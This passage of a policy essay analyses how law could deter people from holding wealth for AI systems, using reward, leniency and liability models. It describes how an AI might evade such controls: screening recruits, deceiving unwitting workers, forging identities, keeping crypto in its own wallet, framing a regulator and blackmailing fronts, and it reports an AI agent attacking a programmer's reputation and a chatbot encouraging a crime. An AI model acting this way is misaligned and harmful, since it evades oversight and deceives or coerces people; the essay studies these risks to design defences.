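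She may trust the state even less. If she thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that it will pay the reward, her price falls from $10.6 million to $2.7 million. If she also expects to wait ten years, as IRS informants often do, and values money 5 per cent less for each year of delay, it falls to $1.7 million. Convincing her that the reward is certain and quick would raise her price by almost $9 million, while doubling the punishment would add about $79,000. An agency with a limited budget should probably spend its money on prompt, well-publicised payments.

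### Recruits who intend to report

A percentage reward might lead some people to front only so they can report the arrangement. Kleven and colleagues note that employees might similarly evade tax and then report themselves if the rewards exceeded the penalties. A person who did this with her own money would lose most of it, but one who fronted for an AI would lose nothing and would gain $10 million on $50 million of the AI's money.

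It could be very useful if some recruits planned to report the AI after receiving its money. If one recruit in ten intends to report, an AI that gives each recruit $50 million loses an average of $5 million per recruit, on top of what it pays those who don't report. The AI could test people with small sums first, but a patient informant would wait until the large sum arrived. In the meantime, however, the AI would have the use of the money, and some informants might keep postponing the report as the account grew.

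One solution would be to require recruits to tell the agency as soon as they receive an offer. The agency could then ask them to accept under its supervision and pay them the full percentage when it seizes the money. Someone who reported only after two years would get less. This would also give people a reason to report offers they didn't want to accept. A share of the hidden assets doesn't do this, because someone who refuses an offer has no assets to report.

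An AI would try to identify such people. It could read what potential recruits had written online, prefer those with secrets, or test them by posing as an investigator and offering a reward for information. Anyone who accepted would never receive the $50 million. Fronts who knew about this trick might ignore a genuine offer from the government. An agency should therefore let suspected fronts make the first approach, through a lawyer or at a government office, and not contact them with offers of money.

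If the AI could reliably find someone who would never report for money, the reward would have no effect on her price.

### What cartels show about leniency

Price-fixing cartels provide the best evidence on whether offenders report each other. In August 1993 the U.S. Justice Department began guaranteeing immunity to only the first company in each cartel to confess. By the late 1990s these confessions had become the department's main way of finding cartels, and more than 50 other competition authorities have since adopted similar programmes.

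In *Divide et Impera* (2004), the economist Giancarlo Spagnolo theorized that leniency protects a company that betrays its partners and makes every cartel member worry that another will confess first. In his model, the state could deter cartels without any investigations by using the other members' fines to reward the first company that confesses. He and his colleagues later ran a laboratory experiment that supported part of this theory. When the first member to report got immunity, high fines strongly deterred cartels even if the authorities had no chance of discovering them independently. Without leniency, the chance of discovery mattered more.

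Severe penalties can therefore matter a lot when each offender fears that the others will report them. The surveyor doesn't have this fear, because the AI can't claim immunity and would lose its money by reporting her. Leniency is more promising against a recruiter with thirty fronts, provided each front's evidence could convict the recruiter and expose the other fronts.

Real cartels are harder to study than laboratory ones. Harrington and Chang (2009), in *Birth and Death of Cartels*, point out that researchers see only the cartels that the authorities discover. A policy that exposes more existing cartels and prevents new ones could raise or lower the number of convictions. The same would be true of fronts, so an agency could not judge a reward programme by counting convictions.

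Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, dealt with this by modelling the pattern an effective leniency programme should produce. Discoveries should jump when leniency begins, as existing cartel members confess, and then decline as fewer cartels form. He applied the model to all American cartel indictments and similar charging documents over 20 years, and the results were consistent with better detection and stronger deterrence. This evidence is indirect, since other changes in enforcement or the economy could produce a similar pattern.

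The European evidence is weaker. Brenner (2009) studied cases from 1990 to 2003 and found no sign that the European Commission's first leniency programme, introduced in 1996, had made collusion harder. The Commission revised the programme in 2002, too late for his data to show much about the new version. Zhou (2016), in *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement*, used cases from 1996 to 2014 and found that after the revision, companies were quicker to apply for leniency before an investigation.

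Even so, more than three-quarters of the companies that applied first for leniency in European cases did so after their cartel had collapsed, and more than half applied after the Commission had raided the suspects. Leniency in those cases helped the Commission prove its case but didn't break up a working cartel. A front who confesses after the AI has emptied the account would likewise be too late to prevent the loss.

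Zhou also found that an investigation in one market made companies more likely to confess to cartels in other markets. If fronts behave the same way, seizing one account could prompt confessions from others who front for the same AI, but only if they know they are connected.

Leniency could backfire if prosecutors spend all their time on companies that confess and stop looking for the others. Cartels whose members trust each other would then be safer. An agency that relied on fronts to report themselves could likewise stop looking for those who would never confess.

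### Punishing only one side

Some economists would go further and exempt one party to a corrupt deal from punishment. In 2011 Kaushik Basu, then chief economic adviser to India's finance ministry, proposed this for "harassment bribes", which people pay to get something they are already entitled to, such as a passport or a tax refund. If the law punishes both sides, both want to keep the bribe secret. Basu would make it legal to pay such a bribe, keep the penalty for demanding one, and return the money to the payer after a conviction. Officials would then expect people to report them and would be less likely to demand bribes.

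Abbink and colleagues (*Letting the Briber Go Free*, 2014) tested immunity for bribe payers in a laboratory experiment. Immunity had the potential to reduce bribery substantially, but it worked less well when the payer had little to gain by reporting or when the official could retaliate.

Basu limited his proposal to victims of extortion, but the surveyor is a volunteer. A law that never punished fronts would make *S* zero whether or not they reported, and without a reward for reporting, the surveyor would then accept almost any payment. Immunity that depends on reporting works better here because fronts who stay silent can still be punished.

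Both of the experiment's weaknesses would arise with fronting. A percentage reward is large only if the account is large, so a front with a $20,000 account could earn only $4,000. Retaliation could also offset part of a large reward. If the surveyor expects the AI to publish her private messages or ruin her business, and would pay $2 million to avoid this, her price falls from $10.6 million to $8.5 million. For a front with a $5 million account, the same threat would outweigh the whole reward.

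## Fronts whom penalties and rewards may not reach

The surveyor in the worked example knows her client is an AI, wants money, and lives where the police can arrest her. An AI that couldn't pay her enough to stay silent could look for someone who knew less, was more loyal or lived beyond the reach of the police, or it could try to manage without a human front.

### Workers who can't tell who hired them

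AI systems can already hire people online. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents post jobs, choose a worker and release the payment when the work is done. It now advertises more than 787,000 profiles. According to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, the site launched with payment in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrency tokens designed to hold a steady value. Some clients disclosed that they were AIs. One offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowd with a sign saying that an AI was paying them to hold it.

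The Decoder thought the site was probably a gimmick. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) took it more seriously in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* and collected the 303 job postings publicly visible on 20 February. The site gives each client an identifier that depends on how the client connects. These identifiers indicate that 204 postings came through a web browser and 99 came from software, through either the site's programming interface or the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools.

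The type of connection doesn't prove whether a person or an AI wrote the posting, because people can use software connections and AIs can operate browsers. But some of the 99 look automated. One account posted 20 jobs under three names, typically 28 seconds apart.

Two researchers separately judged whether each posting was abusive, and agreed on 92 per cent. The abusive jobs included opening accounts for someone else, impersonating people, gathering information about places or individuals, and faking interest on social media. The study lists 35 postings, about 12 per cent of the sample, under its six categories of abuse. But it counts 51 postings as abusive, or 17 per cent, when testing screening rules, so the true share is unclear.

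The sample is small, and more than half of the postings date from the site's launch week. Workers had filled fewer than 3 per cent of the 12,049 places on offer, so the study is better evidence of what clients wanted than of what workers did.

The most important finding for fronting is that 300 of the 303 postings were labeled "human", including all 99 that came from software, so workers could not reliably tell whether a client was a person. None of the jobs that Mehta and Deshkumar describe involved holding wealth for an AI. The closest offered $150 for each verified account that a worker opened on a financial platform, and 35 people applied.

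Suppose a man answers a similar posting and is hired to keep a brokerage account for Marcus, the supposed investor in Singapore. When the broker asks whether an AI controls the account, the man says no and believes it. Because he suspected nothing, he has not committed the draft offence. He therefore expects neither a punishment nor a reward, and the break-even formula gives a price of zero. The AI only has to pay him what he would charge for an honest job.

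Forfeiture still works, because the AI's money is in the account whatever the man believes. He could become a very good informant if he discovered the truth, since he could report the account at once without confessing to a crime. The AI would have to keep deceiving him for as long as it used the account, though this may not be difficult if he never has a reason to check.

### When the innocent worker is the only human involved

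An old English murder case shows how the law normally treats people who unknowingly carry out a crime. A man named Saunders poisoned an apple and gave it to his wife. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court treated her as an innocent agent and convicted Saunders of murder because he had set the crime in motion.

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) argues that this reasoning fails if an AI takes Saunders's place. The AI is not a legal person and has no guilty mind that a court would recognise. Its user may have told it only to make money, and its developer may not have foreseen the crime. If the worker didn't know about the crime either, nobody is liable.

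Krook examines the liability of the user, the AI, the developer and the worker in each of five scenarios. Of the 20 results, he counts one in which the party is clearly liable, ten in which liability depends on what the party knew, intended or neglected, and nine in which the party is not liable. This count makes the gap in liability look larger than it is, because five of the nine are for the AI itself, including one where the user ordered the crime and is plainly guilty. The size of the gap depends on how often AI systems commit crimes that their users didn't want.

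Fronting makes the problem worse because the work itself can seem legal. A worker whom an AI hires to collect stolen goods may notice that something is wrong, but looking after an account for a busy foreign investor can seem routine, and the only thing wrong with it may be that the investor is an AI. Krook cites a 1950 English judgment, *Johnson v. Youden*, which held that an accomplice must at least know the essential matters that make up the offence. Here the essential matter is the client's identity, which the AI can hide.

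The gap also matters less for fronting than for many other crimes, such as murder, where the victim's family wants somebody punished. The main purpose of a fronting law is to stop an AI from hiding wealth, and the state can take the $3 million without finding a guilty human. If AI systems could own property, a court could also fine the AI. Krook doubts that punishing an AI would achieve much when it can copy itself, but he accepts that fines could bankrupt a group of AI systems that shared an algorithmic corporation.

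### Disclosure, negligence and strict liability

The simplest remedy is to tell workers who is hiring them. Mehta and Deshkumar want marketplaces to label clients accurately and to show whether each job came through a browser or from software. If a law required this, someone who held money for a client labeled as an AI could no longer claim not to know what the client was.

An "AI client" label would sometimes mislead workers. One posting, which an AI agent wrote for its human user, asked someone to bring a soft drink to a man in Barcelona at 19:30. A worker who saw only the label might wrongly think he was working for the agent, so the label should also say whom the agent is acting for.

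A disclosure duty could also apply to people who didn't know they had hired anyone. Mehta and Deshkumar describe seven jobs that seem to have come from an AI coding assistant, possibly without the programmer's knowledge. A small fine would be enough for a mistake like this. The duty's bigger weakness is that an AI looking for a front would lie about being an AI, so the marketplace would have to check its clients' identities, much as a bank does.

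Another option is negligence liability, which would require workers to take reasonable care. Krook thinks courts may develop such a duty as the risks of AI agents become better known. For example, a worker who accepted a huge transfer of money from an AI agent without checking it would be negligent. So would a worker who never questioned why his contact answered every message within two seconds.

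A negligence test would wrongly penalize some people who did their best, such as a man who has never used an AI agent or who reads the client's language badly. Jurors who already know that Marcus was an AI may also overestimate how obvious it was. The test seems acceptable for deciding whether a front keeps his pay, since forfeiture law already considers whether he had reasonable cause to suspect, but negligence is a poor reason to send him to prison.

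Strict liability would make the worker responsible even if he had been careful. Krook proposes it for users and workers where the risk is common knowledge. English law uses strict liability in industries such as chemical manufacturing, partly to encourage vigilance. A chemical company can improve its safety procedures and buy insurance, but a worker who has asked for a video call and seen a convincing face can do little more, except refuse all work from people he has never met.

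Strict liability would also discourage reports. A worker who discovered after a year that Marcus was an AI would already be an offender, so he might keep quiet for fear of prosecution. Krook himself warns that law enforcement may have a strong incentive to hold workers responsible when they are the only people it can identify.

The best combination is probably to require marketplaces to identify and label their clients, and to hold them strictly liable if they don't. Marketplaces can check thousands of clients and spread the cost. Workers would face prison only for what they knew or deliberately avoided learning.

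### People who act out of attachment or conviction

Some people might front for an AI because they are fond of it or believe in its cause. The best-documented case of a chatbot encouraging a serious crime is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who was mentally ill and had long conversations with Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. According to Krook, when Chail told Sarai that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. It called his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II "very wise" and assured him that he could do it. He later took a crossbow into the grounds of a royal residence, where police arrested him. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted.

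Chail's case shows that a person can take a chatbot's approval seriously enough that it affects their decision to commit a crime. The chatbot didn't recruit him for its own ends, because he already had a purpose and it agreed with him. He gained no money from the plan, so a financial reward might not have made him give it up.

Some people also willingly work for an AI character, though not necessarily out of attachment. Mehta and Deshkumar found a listing for a $90 job designing a robot's body, written as though the AI itself wanted the body, and 31 people applied. Truth Terminal's creator openly manages the chatbot's cryptocurrency. In both cases the work was public and apparently lawful, and the people involved may have wanted money or enjoyed the novelty.

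The best recent evidence on persuasion comes from the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In one, 2,888 people had a text conversation and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Some talked to the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. Others talked to one of 18 professional canvassers from a company that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and could win up to £1,000 for doing well. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

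People who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more. In earlier experiments on political opinions, the AI's advantage over champion debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write messages of human length at human speed. This suggests that it succeeded mainly by giving people more information.

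The donation experiment provides little evidence about whether an AI could talk someone into a crime. The participants were giving away part of a small bonus, at no risk to themselves, to a cause that most people approve of, whereas someone who fronts for an AI risks prison to help the AI. The participants had also volunteered for online studies, and the AI was following the researchers' instructions rather than pursuing an aim of its own.

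The effect didn't last either. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could not detect any effect of the earlier conversation. A front has to stay loyal for years, but an AI can talk to its front every day, and the experiments didn't test repeated persuasion. The AI might also make false claims, such as that nobody ever gets caught. Participants in the opinion experiments could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive.

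If a front is loyal to the AI, the price in the break-even formula falls by however much helping the AI is worth to her. With a 20 per cent reward, the surveyor's price for hiding $90,000 was $98,000. She would do it for nothing if helping the AI were worth $100,000 to her, but to hide $50 million for nothing, she would have to value helping it at $10.6 million. Loyalty is therefore likely to defeat rewards mainly in small accounts, but an AI with many admirers could use many small accounts.

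Punishment may not work well on a devoted front either. Someone who thinks the law treats AI systems unjustly might be proud to go to prison. Her relatives are a better source of reports, since they may resent the AI and worry about what she is doing with her time and money. She might also report the account herself if she came to feel the AI had deceived her. An agency could make this easier by offering leniency that doesn't expire as soon as an investigation starts.

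### People out of reach

An AI can hire someone who lives where fronting is legal. The jobs in the marketplace sample covered 46 countries, and 92 per cent of the jobs allowed remote work. Krook points out that Britain already applies some of its corporate crime laws, including those on bribery, money laundering and tax evasion, to conduct abroad, and he expects it to do the same for crimes involving AI. A prosecutor could then charge a foreign front, but another country would still have to arrest him and hand him over.

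If a man in another country holds an American brokerage account for an AI, the United States can still seize the account. It can also pay him for reporting it, and a reward of $1 million on a $5 million account would be especially attractive in a poor country. But if the money is in a foreign bank, the American authorities can't seize it or pay a reward out of it without help from the country where the bank is. Governments could agree to share what they seize, which would give that country a reason to cooperate.

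Rewards work on people whom punishment can't frighten, provided that they want money and live long enough to receive it. Suppose the surveyor is dying and has no savings, so punishment would barely hurt her. If punishment were the only deterrent, she would accept nearly any payment. With a 20 per cent reward on $50 million, she should still ask for about $10.5 million, almost as much as before. A reward that takes ten years to arrive would be unlikely to sway her. An early payment, or one that her family could inherit, would make more difference to her than a longer sentence.

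An AI might prefer to recruit such people, because they need the money and may not ask questions. Heavy sentences would then fall mainly on people who were poor or ill, and would do little to deter them. Prosecutors would do better to concentrate on whoever recruited them.

### Arrangements without a front

If an AI opens an account with forged documents and a computer-generated face, there is nobody to punish or reward. The same is true if it steals an identity, as some of the North Korean programmers did, although an innocent person may then have to explain an account he has never heard of. The bank or broker then has to catch the fraud itself. Requiring new customers to appear in person would help, but the AI might then pay someone to open the account and hand over the password. The marketplace job that offered $150 for each verified account worked in a similar way.

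A person who sells an account is easier to deter than a forged identity, because he knows the account exists and can report it. But he may have received only one payment and not know how much money went into the account later. A percentage reward would mean little to him unless the agency told him, for example, that sellers of similar accounts had earned $50,000 on average.

An AI can also keep cryptocurrency in its own wallet. Whoever has the wallet's secret keys can spend the money, and no bank has to approve the transfer. Krook cites research on AI agents that operate with their own wallets. If only the AI has the keys, no human front knows about the money and no broker asks who controls it. The state could win a forfeiture case and still be unable to collect. Stablecoin issuers can often freeze their coins, but nobody can freeze bitcoin this way.

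The AI still has to spend the money on something. To get computing power, it has to buy from a company, and to get dollars in a bank, it has to convert its cryptocurrency through an exchange. The law can require these businesses to check who is paying and can reward their employees for reporting suspicious customers. The law has much less influence over an AI that trades only with other AI systems or pays workers directly in cryptocurrency.

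Stronger penalties for human fronts would make all these alternatives more attractive. If the surveyor's price rises from $79,000 to $10.6 million, an AI can spend far more on forging identities or protecting a wallet before hiring the surveyor becomes cheaper. A fall in the number of human fronts therefore wouldn't prove that AI systems were hiding less wealth.

### Innocent users of AI agents

A woman who lets an AI agent invest her savings isn't fronting, but she may not know what the law counts as fronting. If she reads that a retired teacher went to prison over an account that an AI ran, she might stop using the agent, even though it does nothing illegal and earns her more than she could by investing the money herself.

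She also has reason to worry about mistakes by software that looks for fronts. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple rules for finding abusive jobs. The rules flagged 52 postings, only one of which was harmless. The sample contained about 250 harmless postings, so the rules wrongly flagged roughly 0.4 per cent of them.

If a similar system for finding fronts had the same error rate, and 5 million honest customers let AI agents run their accounts, it would wrongly flag about 20,000 of them. Even if there were 1,000 real fronts and it found them all, it would flag 20 innocent people for every guilty one. The actual error rate would probably be higher, because the abusive jobs were crude and easy to recognise, while a fronted account can look exactly like an honest one.

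A computer flag should therefore lead to questions, not to the seizure of someone's savings. The law could also protect customers who tell their broker that they use an AI agent, keep the right to withdraw the money, and have made no promise to the agent. The broker could record this on a one-page form. Some fronts would lie on the form, but the lie would be evidence against them.

### False accusations and blackmail

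Research on rewards has shown that false reports can weaken deterrence. An AI could both invent evidence and create a real money trail. Suppose an AI sends $50,000 to a regulator's cryptocurrency wallet without asking her, and then reports her as its front. It can easily fabricate messages in which she seems to ask for the money. The AI might be willing to lose $50,000 to get her suspended.

Krook cites a case in which an AI agent wrote and published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. The programmer thought the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code. The agent did not accuse him of a crime, but the case suggests that an AI may attack someone's reputation to achieve a goal. A human competitor could likewise attack the reputation of a company whose AI agents trade successfully, hoping that the authorities would freeze the company's accounts for a few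 weeks.

An AI can also benefit from threatening to report someone. Once it has emptied the teacher's account, it has no money there to lose, so it can threaten to expose him unless he opens another one. The longer the prison sentence he faces, the more he will do to avoid it. An innocent woman might also give in to blackmail if she thought a jury would believe forged messages.

The draft offence gives the regulator some protection because it requires an agreement or understanding with the AI. The law should also make clear that receiving unsolicited money is not an offence if the recipient reports it within, say, 30 days of noticing it. People who knowingly make false reports should face prosecution, but this will deter human rivals more than an AI that nobody can identify.

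### Whether harsh penalties would destroy lawful trade

Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to face fines that would seem severe for similar breaches by people. They warn that harsh penalties could harm lawful trade, but argue that the burden is lighter for unusually competent actors, who find it easier to comply.

An AI with a cap on its assets ought to know how much it owns, and it can check before every transaction. But it may not know what its copies own, so compliance could be difficult if the law adds their assets together.

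The reply doesn't cover human fronts. The teacher is not unusually competent, and he may have to work out whether a client is a human or an AI that is very good at pretending to be one. The more capable the AI is, the harder it is for him to obey the law. If penalties should depend on how easily a person can comply, they should be lower for the teacher than for a broker or a professional recruiter, who can afford proper checks.

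Fear of prosecution could also stop ordinary people from working for AI systems. Suppose a woman can earn $25 by photographing a building for an AI, and the job is worth $5 more to her than anything else she could do with the time. If she thinks there is a one in 100,000 chance that somebody will wrongly prosecute her for fronting, and that this would cost her $1 million, her expected loss is $10. That is more than the $5 she would gain, so she should turn the job down, and both she and the AI lose a useful exchange.

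A tiny risk like this wouldn't matter to someone who expected to earn thousands of dollars, so an overly broad law would do the most damage to small jobs. Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights depends on exchanges like these. If people became afraid to accept such jobs, AI systems would gain less from keeping the peace.

A fronting law can avoid much of this harm by leaving ordinary work alone. It should state that payment for a completed job belongs to the worker, even if the client was an AI that had broken its duties, unless the worker knew the job was a cover for hiding assets. The woman could then keep her $25 without having to find out who wanted the photograph.
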